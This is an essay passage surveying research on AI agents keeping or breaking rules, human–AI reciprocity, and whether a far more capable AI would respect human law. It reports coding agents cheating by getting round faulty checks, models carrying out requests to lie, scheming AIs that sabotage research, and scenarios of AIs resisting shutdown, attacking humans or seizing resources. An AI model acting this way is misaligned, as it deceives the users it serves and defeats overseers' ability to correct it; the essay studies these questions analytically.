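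Timing explains some of the difference between models. The scripted teammate sent its message only after every agent had run the checks once. By then 86 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol agents had cheated, and none of them read the message. Most DeepSeek and Qwen agents had tried an honest solution first, so they could still decide whether to cheat.

Agents that cheated were also more likely to describe cheating as normal if the teammate had said so (13.7 per cent) than if it had stayed silent (3.4 per cent). Some called it "the team norm", although they had heard from only one teammate. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a real incident in 2026 in which OpenAI test agents carried out an unauthorised attack on another company and cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. However, agents that found the others' messages were probably already looking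 for ways to cheat.

Ozer and colleagues found no clear evidence that the tested agents influenced each other. Only 60 of the 1,260 agents posted anything in the chat, so they had little opportunity to do so. In teams where another tested agent had posted, 30 of the 46 DeepSeek agents that read such a post cheated (65%), as did 15 of the 25 that didn't read one (60%). These samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

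Few agents tried to correct the cheating teammate. Two Claude Opus agents urged it to confess, and both Claude models mentioned its cheating in about nine out of ten of their final reports to the user, compared with at most a fifth for the other models. Half of the teams had learned that a human auditor would read the chat. This made agents more likely to post about their tasks, which the instructions forbade. Most of those posts reported the faulty check, seemingly to inform the auditor.

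The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their main figures, because they tested agents under different conditions. Vaid's agents could see a working cheat that the system had already accepted, while Ozer's had only a teammate's statement to go on. Every agent in Ozer's study had read that its task would be accepted once all the checks passed, and that it had already failed three times. Vaid found that a statement like the first could prompt cheating by itself, which may be why so many of Ozer's agents cheated when their teammate said nothing. Ozer's instructions forbade agents to alter the checks but, unlike Vaid's, didn't forbid every other way of getting around them. Agents may therefore have seen some of what Ozer and colleagues count as cheating as an unwelcome but permitted shortcut.

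### Why the human figures are not comparable

Gächter and colleagues found that 55 per cent of people still waited at the traffic light after watching six others jump it, so people seem far more likely than Vaid's agents to keep a rule when their peers break it. Younger people were more easily influenced. In *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword*, which used the same task, 61 per cent of participants who had waited at first jumped the light after seeing three examples of rule-breaking, while only 29 per cent of those who had jumped it at first waited after seeing three examples of rule-following.

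These numbers are not a fair basis for ranking people against agents, because the two faced different situations. The people at the traffic light already knew how to break the rule, so they didn't learn how from watching others. They saw others jump the light, but they saw no official message saying that this was acceptable. They gained about 50 cents by jumping it, whereas an agent that kept the rule failed its task.

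The percentages for people and agents also measure different things. If 55 per cent of people wait, some individuals wait and others don't, whereas the 94 per cent cheating rate among agents means that a single model cheated in 94 per cent of its runs. Twenty thousand agents running on a few models provide a lot of evidence about those models, but they aren't a sample of twenty thousand different characters. To compare the variety among agents with the variety among people, we should count each model as one individual, and the few models tested range from never cheating to always cheating.

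### Finding an unconditional follower

Claude Opus 5.5 is the best candidate so far for an unconditional follower, since it kept the rule in both studies. It didn't cheat in any of the 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, but that doesn't establish that it never would. Even if the runs were fully independent, a model that cheated 3.5 per cent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of completing all 84 without cheating. Vaid also notes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues.

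A model can also ignore its peers and still break a rule for another reason. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models, none of them from Anthropic, as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation favoured environmentally certified suppliers, but the cheapest of these charged $5,200 for toner that an uncertified supplier sold for $2,800. When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certification and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time, but no model complied in every condition the study tested.

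Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Even if the fine had been certain, it would only have cancelled the saving from breaking the rule, so this resembles both Becker's calculation and the day-care centres in Haifa. Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8 to 92 per cent when the prompt said that another company had been fined. The rise may reflect peer influence, but the news also made a fine seem more likely.

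An urgent deadline reduced compliance the most. With a low fine and no further instruction to obey the law, it cut every model's compliance to 9 per cent or below. However, the prompts in that test described the regulation neutrally rather than as an order, so some models may not have treated it as binding. When Okamoto and colleagues added an instruction to follow the law whatever the user asked, Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100 per cent compliance, but most of the others stayed below half.

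A perfect record also doesn't show why a model obeys. An agent that reports a faulty check may respect the rule, or it may be trying to help a user who needs a program that really works. To separate these motives, researchers could give agents a rule that only slows down their work, as pointless as waiting at the imaginary traffic light. In some runs the agents would learn that hardly any others keep the rule, and in other runs that nearly all do. In separate runs, researchers would vary how many of the others approve of breaking it.

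In a test of whether agents keep a rule when their peers break it, the person who set the rule would have to confirm in every run that it still applied. Otherwise an agent that saw a breach go unpunished could reasonably conclude that the rule had lapsed. Every agent would also need to know from the start how to break the rule, so that it couldn't learn how from a peer. A model that nearly always kept the rule, and did so equally often in all conditions, would be an unconditional follower of that rule. Researchers would then have to repeat the test with many other rules, under deadlines and with more at stake.

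Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are in an experiment. Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying logs from agents at work and cutting the channels through which the agents affect one another. Researchers could also replay the moment when a deployed agent kept a rule, but add messages from teammates who had broken it.

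## Do people and AI agents reciprocate with each other?

Drivers often let in a car waiting at a side road, although they will probably never meet its driver again. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) asked whether people would be as courteous to machines, such as a self-driving car with no passengers. They ran nine experiments in which people played against either another person or a program that copied the choices of earlier human players.

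### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

In their trust game, the first player could end the game, giving each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player could then give both of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The table also includes three other well-known games and one the researchers designed, in which the partner takes a risk purely to be kind.

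| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity game, after a kind move | 43% | 22% |

People trusted the machines about as much as they trusted other people. In the trust game, 83 per cent of second players had expected the AI agent to cooperate, and 79 per cent had expected a person to. They also had no special wish to beat a machine. In the stag hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner ends up ahead of the partner but with less than cooperating would have earned, and the difference between how often people cooperated with machines and with people was small enough to be chance. People cooperated less with machines only when they gained by it, and those who exploited a cooperative machine felt less guilty than those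 who exploited a cooperative person.

This differs from how people treat outsiders. According to Karpus and colleagues, people cooperate less with members of another group because they expect less cooperation from them, but here they expected as much from AI agents as from people. In a later version of the trust game, the researchers told some players that the AI agent was earning money for an institution, and people still exploited it. So the exploitation doesn't seem to depend on believing that taking points from a program hurts nobody, though people might behave differently if a particular person stood to lose.

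In those games, the machine could not respond. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a learning program. The researchers told half of the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest. The program rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long runs of defection. When people thought the program was human, they cooperated with it more than people did with real humans. When they knew it was a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points and the program lost this advantage.

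In the first round, people's beliefs about their partner made no clear difference to how much they cooperated. From the second round on, they cooperated less with a partner they believed was a bot, regardless of its previous move. Telling another 190 people that they would do better to treat the bot like a person had no effect. As people defected, the program lowered its target payoff, which made it less likely to attempt mutual cooperation.

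### Playing with GPT-5.2

The bots in these experiments could not hold a conversation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2 and the rest with one another. After each round, there was an 80 per cent chance of another. Even selfish players therefore had good reason to cooperate, because with the payoffs used (37, 30, 17 and 0), the formula given earlier requires a chance of at least (37 − 30)/(37 − 17), or 35 per cent.

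| Partner | Communication | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | One chat before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | A chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person | A chat before every round | about 77% |

People who could chat cooperated at least as much with the model as with a person. Cooperation was about eight points higher with the model, but the difference was of borderline significance and was no longer clear in the last three of the seven games. A single chat may have been enough because GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating at least nine times in ten and rarely defected first, so there was little to renegotiate. When cooperation broke down, the person had nearly always defected first.

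These results contradict the earlier ones less than they seem to. Nobody played a person without chatting, so we can't tell whether people would have treated a silent person better than a silent GPT-5.2. Exploiting the model also brought poor returns, because it played roughly tit-for-tat and punished defection for longer than people do. In the trust game, by contrast, the second players could take the money and never play the machine again.

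People also reciprocated differently with a person than with the model. When they could chat before every round, an estimated 40 per cent played tit-for-tat against a person, making it the most common strategy, but nobody seemed to play it against the model. The most common strategy against the model was unconditional cooperation, also at 40 per cent, compared with 15 per cent against a person. People may have trusted the model so much that they stopped making their cooperation depend on its cooperation. But Anwar and Georgalos caution that when almost everyone cooperates, a player who would have retaliated looks the same as one who wouldn't.

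### Groups that may include AI

In larger groups, people may respond more to what the group does than to whether one member is an AI. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (*Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, 2026) had groups of three people play ten rounds of a public goods game with a simple scripted bot. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Contributions were nearly the same either way, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 4 tokens out of 100.

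The participants saw only the group's total, however, so they never learned what the supposed AI had given. They behaved in much the same way whether the bot contributed everything or nothing. The experiment therefore suggests that the label "AI" doesn't ruin cooperation in a group, but it is a weak test of whether people reciprocate a machine's actions.

Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, studied AI as a tool that players might use rather than as a player. Groups of four people made all the decisions themselves. Some participants were forbidden to use AI and told that the ban applied to everyone in their group. Others were also forbidden to use it but were told that some members of their group might be using it.

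Participants first played a public goods game with the same payoffs as Gächter's. They then played a weakest-link game, in which each person divides 20 hours between a private project and a joint one, and the joint project is only as good as its least committed member:

my payoff = 20 − my hours on the joint project + 1.6 × the lowest hours anyone gives

If all four give 20 hours, each earns 32, but if one gives nothing, the other three earn nothing. This is a coordination game, because a person who is sure the others will work hard does best to work hard too. Atella-Suri and Kube expected AI advice to raise effort by making people more confident that the others would see this.

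| Average | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed, out of 20 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Hours given, out of 20 | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| Conditional cooperators | 73% | 80% |
| Felt closeness, from 1 to 11 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

Contributions in the public goods game fell by about 22 per cent, and effort in the weakest-link game fell by about 18 per cent. The share of conditional cooperators did not change significantly, so most people were still willing to match what others gave. They seem to have expected others to do or demand less. In the public goods game, they thought others would consider 6.6 tokens an appropriate contribution, down from 8.6, although their forecast of what others would actually give barely changed. In the weakest-link game, they expected others to put in 9.4 hours of effort, down from 11.4.

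In the weakest-link game, a small loss of confidence in the other players can stop someone from working an extra hour. The extra hour always takes away 1 and returns 1.6 only if all three others give at least as much, so a selfish player needs to think that at least 62.5 per cent likely. If the player thinks each of the others is 90 per cent likely to give that much, independently, the chance that all three will is 0.9³, or 73 per cent, and the player works the extra hour. At 80 per cent each, the chance falls to 51 per cent, which is too low for the player to work it.

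Social distance may also have weakened people's sense of obligation. Participants felt less close to members who might use AI, and conditional cooperators responded a little less strongly to what others gave. But the researchers measured closeness after the games, so they can't tell whether it caused the fall in contributions. The fall was only just statistically significant in a one-sided test.

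People may also have resented a rule that applied to them but not to everyone. An earlier experiment, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), gives this idea some support. Participants could let an LLM make their decisions, and often did. According to Atella-Suri and Kube's summary, trust and cooperation fell when people knew that an LLM had decided for their partner, but not when they were unsure whether one had.

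Suspicion of AI advice is reasonable for some models but not others. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models for advice on the public goods game 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 cases and everything in 54.

### Telling a machine to cheat

A person who deals with an agent is usually also dealing with whoever instructed it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people saw ten die rolls and earned between 1 and 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the rolls themselves and others had a program do it.

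| How people made their reports | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule saying what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People were more likely to ask for a lie the less precisely they had to spell it out. Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from dishonesty without having to see themselves as dishonest. The last figure is less bad than it looks, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been "honest" 14 per cent of the time. But the main results held when the researchers used the numbers reported instead of these categories.

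When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked it of machines about as often as of human assistants. Human assistants carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing lost them money. Four LLMs carried out about 95 per cent of such requests in the die-rolling task and about 60 per cent in a second task, where cheating meant under-reporting income to pay less tax to the Red Cross.

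A general reminder about honesty did little to stop most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best, but someone would have to write such a ban for every task. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and we can't infer from Claude Opus 5.5's results in the coding experiments whether newer models would refuse. It didn't cheat in those experiments, but the instructions there forbade cheating, while here the user asked for it.

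Delegation can also improve behaviour, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. The effect of delegation may depend more on what people have to specify, and how far ahead, than on whether a machine carries out their instructions.

### Whether AI agents favour their own kind

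If agents preferred to deal with other agents, people could lose business however well they behaved. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave LLMs two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by an LLM, and asked them to choose one. They also asked 13 human research assistants to choose, without telling them who had written each description.

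| Chose the item that GPT-4 had described | LLMs | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Research papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The people's choices are a rough check on whether the LLM descriptions were simply better. Human readers clearly didn't find them better for products, but only six people judged each kind of item, and the gap disappeared for film summaries by the older GPT-3.5. Some models tended to pick whichever item came first, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

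This resembles the favouritism of Tajfel's schoolboys in that the models had nothing to gain from their choice. But the boys had only a group label to go on, while the models saw a style of writing and no label. Yamagishi's explanation fits even less well, because a model that recommends a product can't expect whoever wrote about it to return the favour.

In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) describe "identity" as a useful way to think about the results, but accept that the models may simply respond to a familiar style and therefore rate whatever it describes more highly. Anagnou and Salge count the preference as another emulated stake, inherited from training. Models can reproduce the language of group loyalty. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases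 such as "We are", and many favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others. But the models had learned that "we" from human writers, and it need not refer to LLMs.

Researchers could separate loyalty from style by swapping the labels that say who wrote each description. A model loyal to its own kind should prefer a human description labelled as an LLM's, whereas the label should make no difference if the model responds only to style. Until someone runs this test, a reaction to style is the simpler explanation. Under either explanation, a seller who writes plainly would lose sales and might start paying for an LLM to write the advertisements. Anagnou and Salge point out that this pressure could keep people using LLMs.

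### What reciprocity would need

Neighbours in Shasta County could repay one another because each knew who the other was and expected to meet them again. An AI agent's name is less reliable, because its owner can replace the underlying model overnight. A good record under the old model is then weak evidence of how the new one will behave. The owner can also run a thousand copies, or start again under a new name as easily as an online cheat can. A lasting identity would therefore have to tie the agent to its owner and show when the model or its instructions had changed.

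Reciprocity between people and agents also depends on a record of what each has done. GPT-5.2 could answer defection with defection partly because it was playing the same person again and knew what that person had done. A person who cheats an agent suffers no loss of reputation if nobody hears of it.

A record deters only someone with something to lose. Anagnou and Salge argue that LLMs have no stake in their own continuation, and warn that a penalised agent may apologise and promise to change but behave as before. It is safer to make the agent's owner bear the loss, through lost customers or a deposit. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a player gains 1 by cheating a cooperator. If victims can prove half of all cheating, a deposit of more than 2, forfeited each time cheating is proven, makes cheating unprofitable. But a deposit, like the contracts in CoopEval, brings back central enforcement,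 and an owner who depends on repeat customers may not need one.

Finally, somebody must be responsible for what the agent does. An owner who sets an agent to favour profit can later claim that the machine chose to lie. Holding the owner responsible for the agent's conduct, whatever the instructions were, removes that excuse. Naming the owner might also change how people treat the agent, since they would know whom they were cheating.

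These arrangements rely on incentives, but one current project also looks at how agents reason. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) describes plans by the psychologist Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna, who studies how cultures sustain cooperation, to measure how reliably agents reason about rules and agreements. They will then use lifelike simulations to test which human norms and institutions help groups of agents cooperate. Consistency is one concern because, in earlier research that the project cites, leading models changed up to 22 per cent of their moral judgments when the same considerations came in a different order.

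Levine has also studied how people reason by asking "What if everybody did that?", which even young children seem to do. Taking one extra fish from a lake does no harm, but if every visitor took one, there would be no fish left. The question suits LLM agents particularly well, because thousands of copies of a model may face the same choice and make it the same way.

The project has announced plans but no results so far. Its founders also recognise that agents could become too good at cooperating with each other. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent could keep every promise to each other and still agree on a deal that harms other people, as a cartel does. The researchers therefore plan to judge the agents' norms by explicit standards of fairness as well as by whether the norms last.

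## Would a far more capable AI have reason to keep human law?

Most of the explanations covered so far assume that other people can hurt rule-breakers, if only by refusing to deal with them. That would be true of a cartel of agents, which would still need customers. But an AI far more capable than any person might not need anyone, and it might have little to fear from a court, a boycott or a bad reputation.

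The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could still rely on law. In a short 2009 essay, "Prefer Law To Values", he disagreed with two groups about what to want from robots. Most of the students he asked wanted weak robots that would be stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. About two dozen experts at a workshop held around the same time mostly agreed that what mattered was giving robots the right values.

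### The retiree abroad

If you had to leave your country and choose another, you would want one where you could sell your skills, buy things cheaply and live without much fear of robbery. You would hardly look for one with sickly inhabitants, or study surveys of their moral opinions. If you were retiring, your skills would matter less, but you would still need the locals to respect your property.

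Hanson applies this to machines. While machines are roughly as capable as people, the two can trade. Once machines are vastly more capable, people will have little to sell and will live off what they own, as retirees do. The economy would be so rich that even a small share of it could support them comfortably. A British pensioner in Spain could not defend her flat against the Spanish, but she doesn't need to, because they rely on the same courts and land registry to protect their own homes. Hanson hopes machines will likewise apply the same law to each other and to us.

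His argument is strongest if robbing people would damage the rules the machines need for dealing with one another. If one machine seized a person's savings and the others did nothing, they would all learn that the law doesn't protect owners too weak to defend themselves. Any of them could soon be that weak, because newer machines will overtake them. People's property would also be mixed with the machines' own in the same banks and companies. Even machines that cared nothing for people might therefore punish anyone who robbed a person.

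It is also easier to check whether an agent obeys the law than whether it has good values. An outsider can see whether a banker returned a deposit, but not whether the banker cared about the depositor.

### Creatures too weak to resent us

Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought we would be bound to treat them gently out of humanity, but would owe them no justice, and that they could own nothing against our will. *Hume on Resentment* observes that these creatures can obey, give up possessions and resent their position, and that they lack only power. Hanson's retirees would be in the same position among the machines.

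In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the less an AI needs people's cooperation, the more likely another round must be for cooperation to serve its interests. The chance of another round, δ, must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.5 with the usual payoffs of 3 for cheating a cooperator (T), 2 for mutual cooperation (R) and 1 for mutual defection (P). If an AI instead earns 1.9 a round without people's cooperation, it gains 1 now by cheating and loses only 0.1 in each later round. It must then expect at least ten more rounds, which raises the required δ to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If the AI does just as well without people, it loses nothing by cheating and the required δ is 1, which no real relationship meets because none is certain to continue forever.

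The threshold would fall for people who had come to depend on the AI. If they earned only 0.5 without it, they would have reason to cooperate at any δ of 0.4 or more, even though the AI would have almost no reason to do so.

The same calculation can include Hanson's reply that other machines may stop trusting an AI that cheats people. The table shows the δ the AI would need to stay honest if this loss of trust lowered its earnings by another 1 in every later round.

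| AI's payoff once people stop cooperating | Other machines never react | 10% chance that they react | They always react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 1.9 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Even people who contribute nothing are safe at a δ of 0.5 if the other machines always react to a wrong against a person, but Hume is right if they never react. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether machines would treat a wrong against a person as a wrong.

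### A law among the strong

Powerful parties have kept a law among themselves that left weaker ones out. In 1773 and 1775, chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations sold land to private buyers, whose successors later asked the United States Supreme Court to recognise their title. The court refused. In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823), Chief Justice Marshall explained that the European powers all wanted land in America and needed a rule to avoid war with each other. They agreed that discovery gave a government title against every other European government. They also agreed not to interfere (in the table's terms, not to react) when that government dealt with the inhabitants.

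Hume had already made the comparison. He wrote that Europeans had been tempted by their superiority over native Americans to throw off all restraints of justice towards them.

Hanson could reply that the exclusion was incomplete. According to Marshall, native rights were "in no instance, entirely disregarded", because the inhabitants kept a legal right to occupy and use their land, though not to sell it to whomever they pleased. Hanson could also point out that Europeans and native Americans began with separate legal systems. Machines would start inside our legal system, when people owned almost everything, and their titles to property would usually trace back to a human seller.

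The second reply is better, but the history of property counts against it. Marshall noted that almost every land title in the former colonies depended on grants the Crown had made while native people still lived there. Keeping the settlers' property secure therefore became a reason to leave the old wrongs alone. Being part of the legal system also did not reliably protect the weaker side. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but six years later federal troops drove the Cherokee out, and thousands died.

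Hanson's comparison of humans with pensioners has a similar gap. Young workers could vote to confiscate the savings of the old and don't, but they expect to grow old themselves, and the old can vote too. A machine may expect to become obsolete, but it won't expect to become human, so machines that want protection once they are obsolete can write a rule that covers only obsolete machines.

The argument also assumes that there are several separate AIs, since a lone AI would have no peers whose trust it could lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think it plausible that the first AI of human-level ability will be a single actor, even if it runs as millions of copies, because copies with identical goals could coordinate perfectly.

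### Giving AIs a stake in peace

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, try to make peace pay without relying on what machines think of each other. They start from the present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI has somewhat different goals from its own will want to replace or retrain it. The AI would then fail to achieve those goals, so it has reason to resist, and each side has reason to strike before the other does. They represent this with the following payoffs, the AI's first:

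| | Humans attack | Humans don't |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI doesn't** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with everything at stake. Threatening the AI with penalties won't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be shut down won't help much either. That right benefits the AI only at people's expense, so the AI would expect people to withdraw the right as soon as it became inconvenient.

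Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations already can. An AI might supply a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Nobody could enforce a contract not to start a war, because the war might destroy the courts, but courts can enforce thousands of small exchanges. In their model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking.

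That figure gives future trades the same value as present ones. If δ is the chance that there will be another trade, the expected total is 3/(1 − δ), which passes 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of trades is enough, so Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say in a note that discounting would, in general, simply mean more trades. The result depends on how much trade brings in over time. If an AI values each year's income 5 per cent less than the previous year's, it needs to earn about 250 a year, which takes 83 trades a year. That doesn't seem like many in an economy with billions of contracts, as long as people still have something to sell.

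Even profitable trade doesn't rule out war, because an AI that expects an attack does better to attack too. The more peace is worth to the AI, the less trust it needs. If a future of trade is worth 6,000 to it, it should keep the peace only if it thinks people are at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If that future is worth 10,000, about 17 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest that legal rights could help by signalling what people intend, which is close to McAdams's account of the sign at the junction.

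Salib and Goldstein also argue that people may have something to sell for a long time. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour still gains by paying a slower accountant $300, because the half-hour is worth $500 to her. An AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better itself, so that it could use its chips for work it valued more. But this depends on the AI being short of something people don't need to live. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would do better to take over the power stations and let people starve.

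Trade raises R, the reward for cooperating, and so lowers the δ needed for cooperation. If R rose from 2 to 2.5 while the AI could still earn 1.9 alone, the required δ would fall from 0.91 to 0.45. This is a reply to Hume only while the gains from trade last.

The terms of peace may also be harsh for people. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so it should accept any larger share in peace. But an AI with a 95 per cent chance of winning could expect 76 per cent, so people could keep at most 24 per cent. If the AI could also win without destroying anything, people could keep at most 5 per cent.

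Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity at almost no risk or loss to itself. They propose rights for AIs of roughly human ability, with wide margins on either side. They also recognise that rights would let AIs grow richer and therefore more dangerous. They would withhold any right to self-improvement, reproduction or broad privacy, and would make the other rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become better able to harm people. But those conditions have to be enforced, which gets harder as the AIs grow stronger.

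### Promises an AI could believe

An AI has little reason to keep a bargain if it thinks people will break their side. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI that secretly has its own goals but less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. More capable successors will soon replace it, and they may not share its goals. People could offer it a modest reward, such as a donation to a foundation that represents its interests, if it stopped sabotaging their research and admitted what it wanted. Trustees could hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word.

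Suppose the AI cares only about its expected share of the world's resources and gets nothing if it rebels and fails. It should then accept a deal if

share offered × chance that people pay ≥ chance that a rebellion succeeds

An AI that has a 1 per cent chance of success and thinks people are 50 per cent likely to pay needs an offer of 2 per cent of everything. That is an enormous sum, but an AI with more modest goals might settle for much less. If the AI's chance of success were 60 per cent, it would need 120 per cent of everything, so no offer would be enough.

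At present, the AI would have good reason to doubt that people would pay. It can't sue, and *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems when they test them. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) suggests a way around the AI's inability to sue. The company would sign contracts with several people the AI trusts, agreeing to pay them if the AI behaved as agreed, and they would promise to spend the money as the AI wished. The AI would then need to trust those people's word, but not the company's. It would also need to trust courts to enforce a contract between humans, which they do routinely.

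But the company also controls much of what the AI sees, so the AI can't easily tell a real contract from a forged one. It could check more if it were free to browse the internet and talk to the people involved, but that freedom would make the AI harder for the company to supervise. In discussion of the proposal, critics also worried that AIs would use such arrangements to manipulate people, and that a group of prominent researchers would feel they owed something to a machine.

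These schemes could be useful for a while. Their supporters intend them only for AIs that can't expect to win, and Redwood Research says an obvious problem is that a powerful AI might ignore the offer and try to take over. An AI that grew stronger after accepting a deal would also have to still be willing to keep it.

### Building obedience in

If an AI becomes so strong that nobody can catch or punish it, incentives will no longer restrain it, and only its own respect for the law can. To obey even when it could gain a great deal by breaking the law, it would have to leave that gain out of its calculations and treat the law as Raz's neighbours are supposed to treat the arbitrator's ruling.

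*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and their co-authors, makes a similar proposal. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights, and would require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and obey the law only when breaking it would harm those users' interests, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police.

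They would let agents take some legal risks rather than require perfect obedience to every law. They think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest in government work, where officials often have immunity from lawsuits. A government staffed by AI agents that obey any order could carry out unlawful orders that human employees would refuse. Programmers no longer need to translate statutes into code for agents, because language models can read the law directly.

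Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, proposes using law to teach AI systems how to behave as well as to penalise them for misbehaving, which he says is the role most earlier writers gave it. Courts have spent centuries working out how one person should carry out another's wishes, and AI systems can learn from the answers. Suppose you ask an assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500, and the only room available costs $1,000. Under the law of agency, the assistant should interpret your words in light of what you seem to want, and should not pick the hotel that pays its developer the highest commission. Under criminal law, it should not blackmail the manager to get you a discount, even if you wouldn't mind.

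One of these lessons would matter a great deal in a very capable AI. Boeglin explains that human agents generally can't ignore a client's clear instructions just because they think they know the client's interests better. An AI that had absorbed this rule wouldn't take control of people's lives for their own good.

Built-in obedience has an advantage over the incentives in Hanson's argument, because it could work even if the AI needed no one. But developers would have to be able to produce it and to tell when they had succeeded. An AI can learn exactly what the law requires without caring about it, as a good henchman would. The experiments with faulty checks suggest that some current models keep a rule that others readily break, but those models had little to gain by cheating and couldn't have escaped human control. *Law-Following AI* also warns that there may be a market for henchmen. Even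 if most agents obeyed the law, one that didn't could do serious harm unless the others were willing and able to stop it.

Laws can also be bad, or fail to cover things no legislator imagined. If agents obeyed whatever law was in force, anyone who took control of the legislature would command all of them. Requiring agents to respect the constitution would help, but somebody still has to decide what it means. And legislators wrote most law for people, who sleep, die and can be in only one place at a time. An AI could follow every current rule on buying land or lobbying and still come to own most of a country.

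### Agents that can read each other's code

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two selfish players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even if they meet only once, when each submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects if it isn't.

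| What I submit against that program | What it does | My payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | Cooperates | 2 |
| Any other program that defects | Defects | 1 |
| Any other program that cooperates | Defects | 0 |

Neither player can gain by submitting something else. They need no future meetings, reputations or court, because the program is itself a visible commitment.

The original version is brittle, since one extra space makes two programs count as different. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate, however it is written. Real AI systems are much harder to read than these short programs, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that even their developers only partly understand. An agent would also have to check that the code it had inspected was the code running. Still, one AI might learn to inspect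 another in this way long before anyone could do the same with a human brain.

People would then be at a disadvantage, because an AI could prove to another AI that it would keep a promise, while a person could offer only a signature and a past record. A program that cooperates only with agents it can verify could be an equilibrium, just like one that cooperates only with copies of itself, so AIs could exclude people without disliking them.

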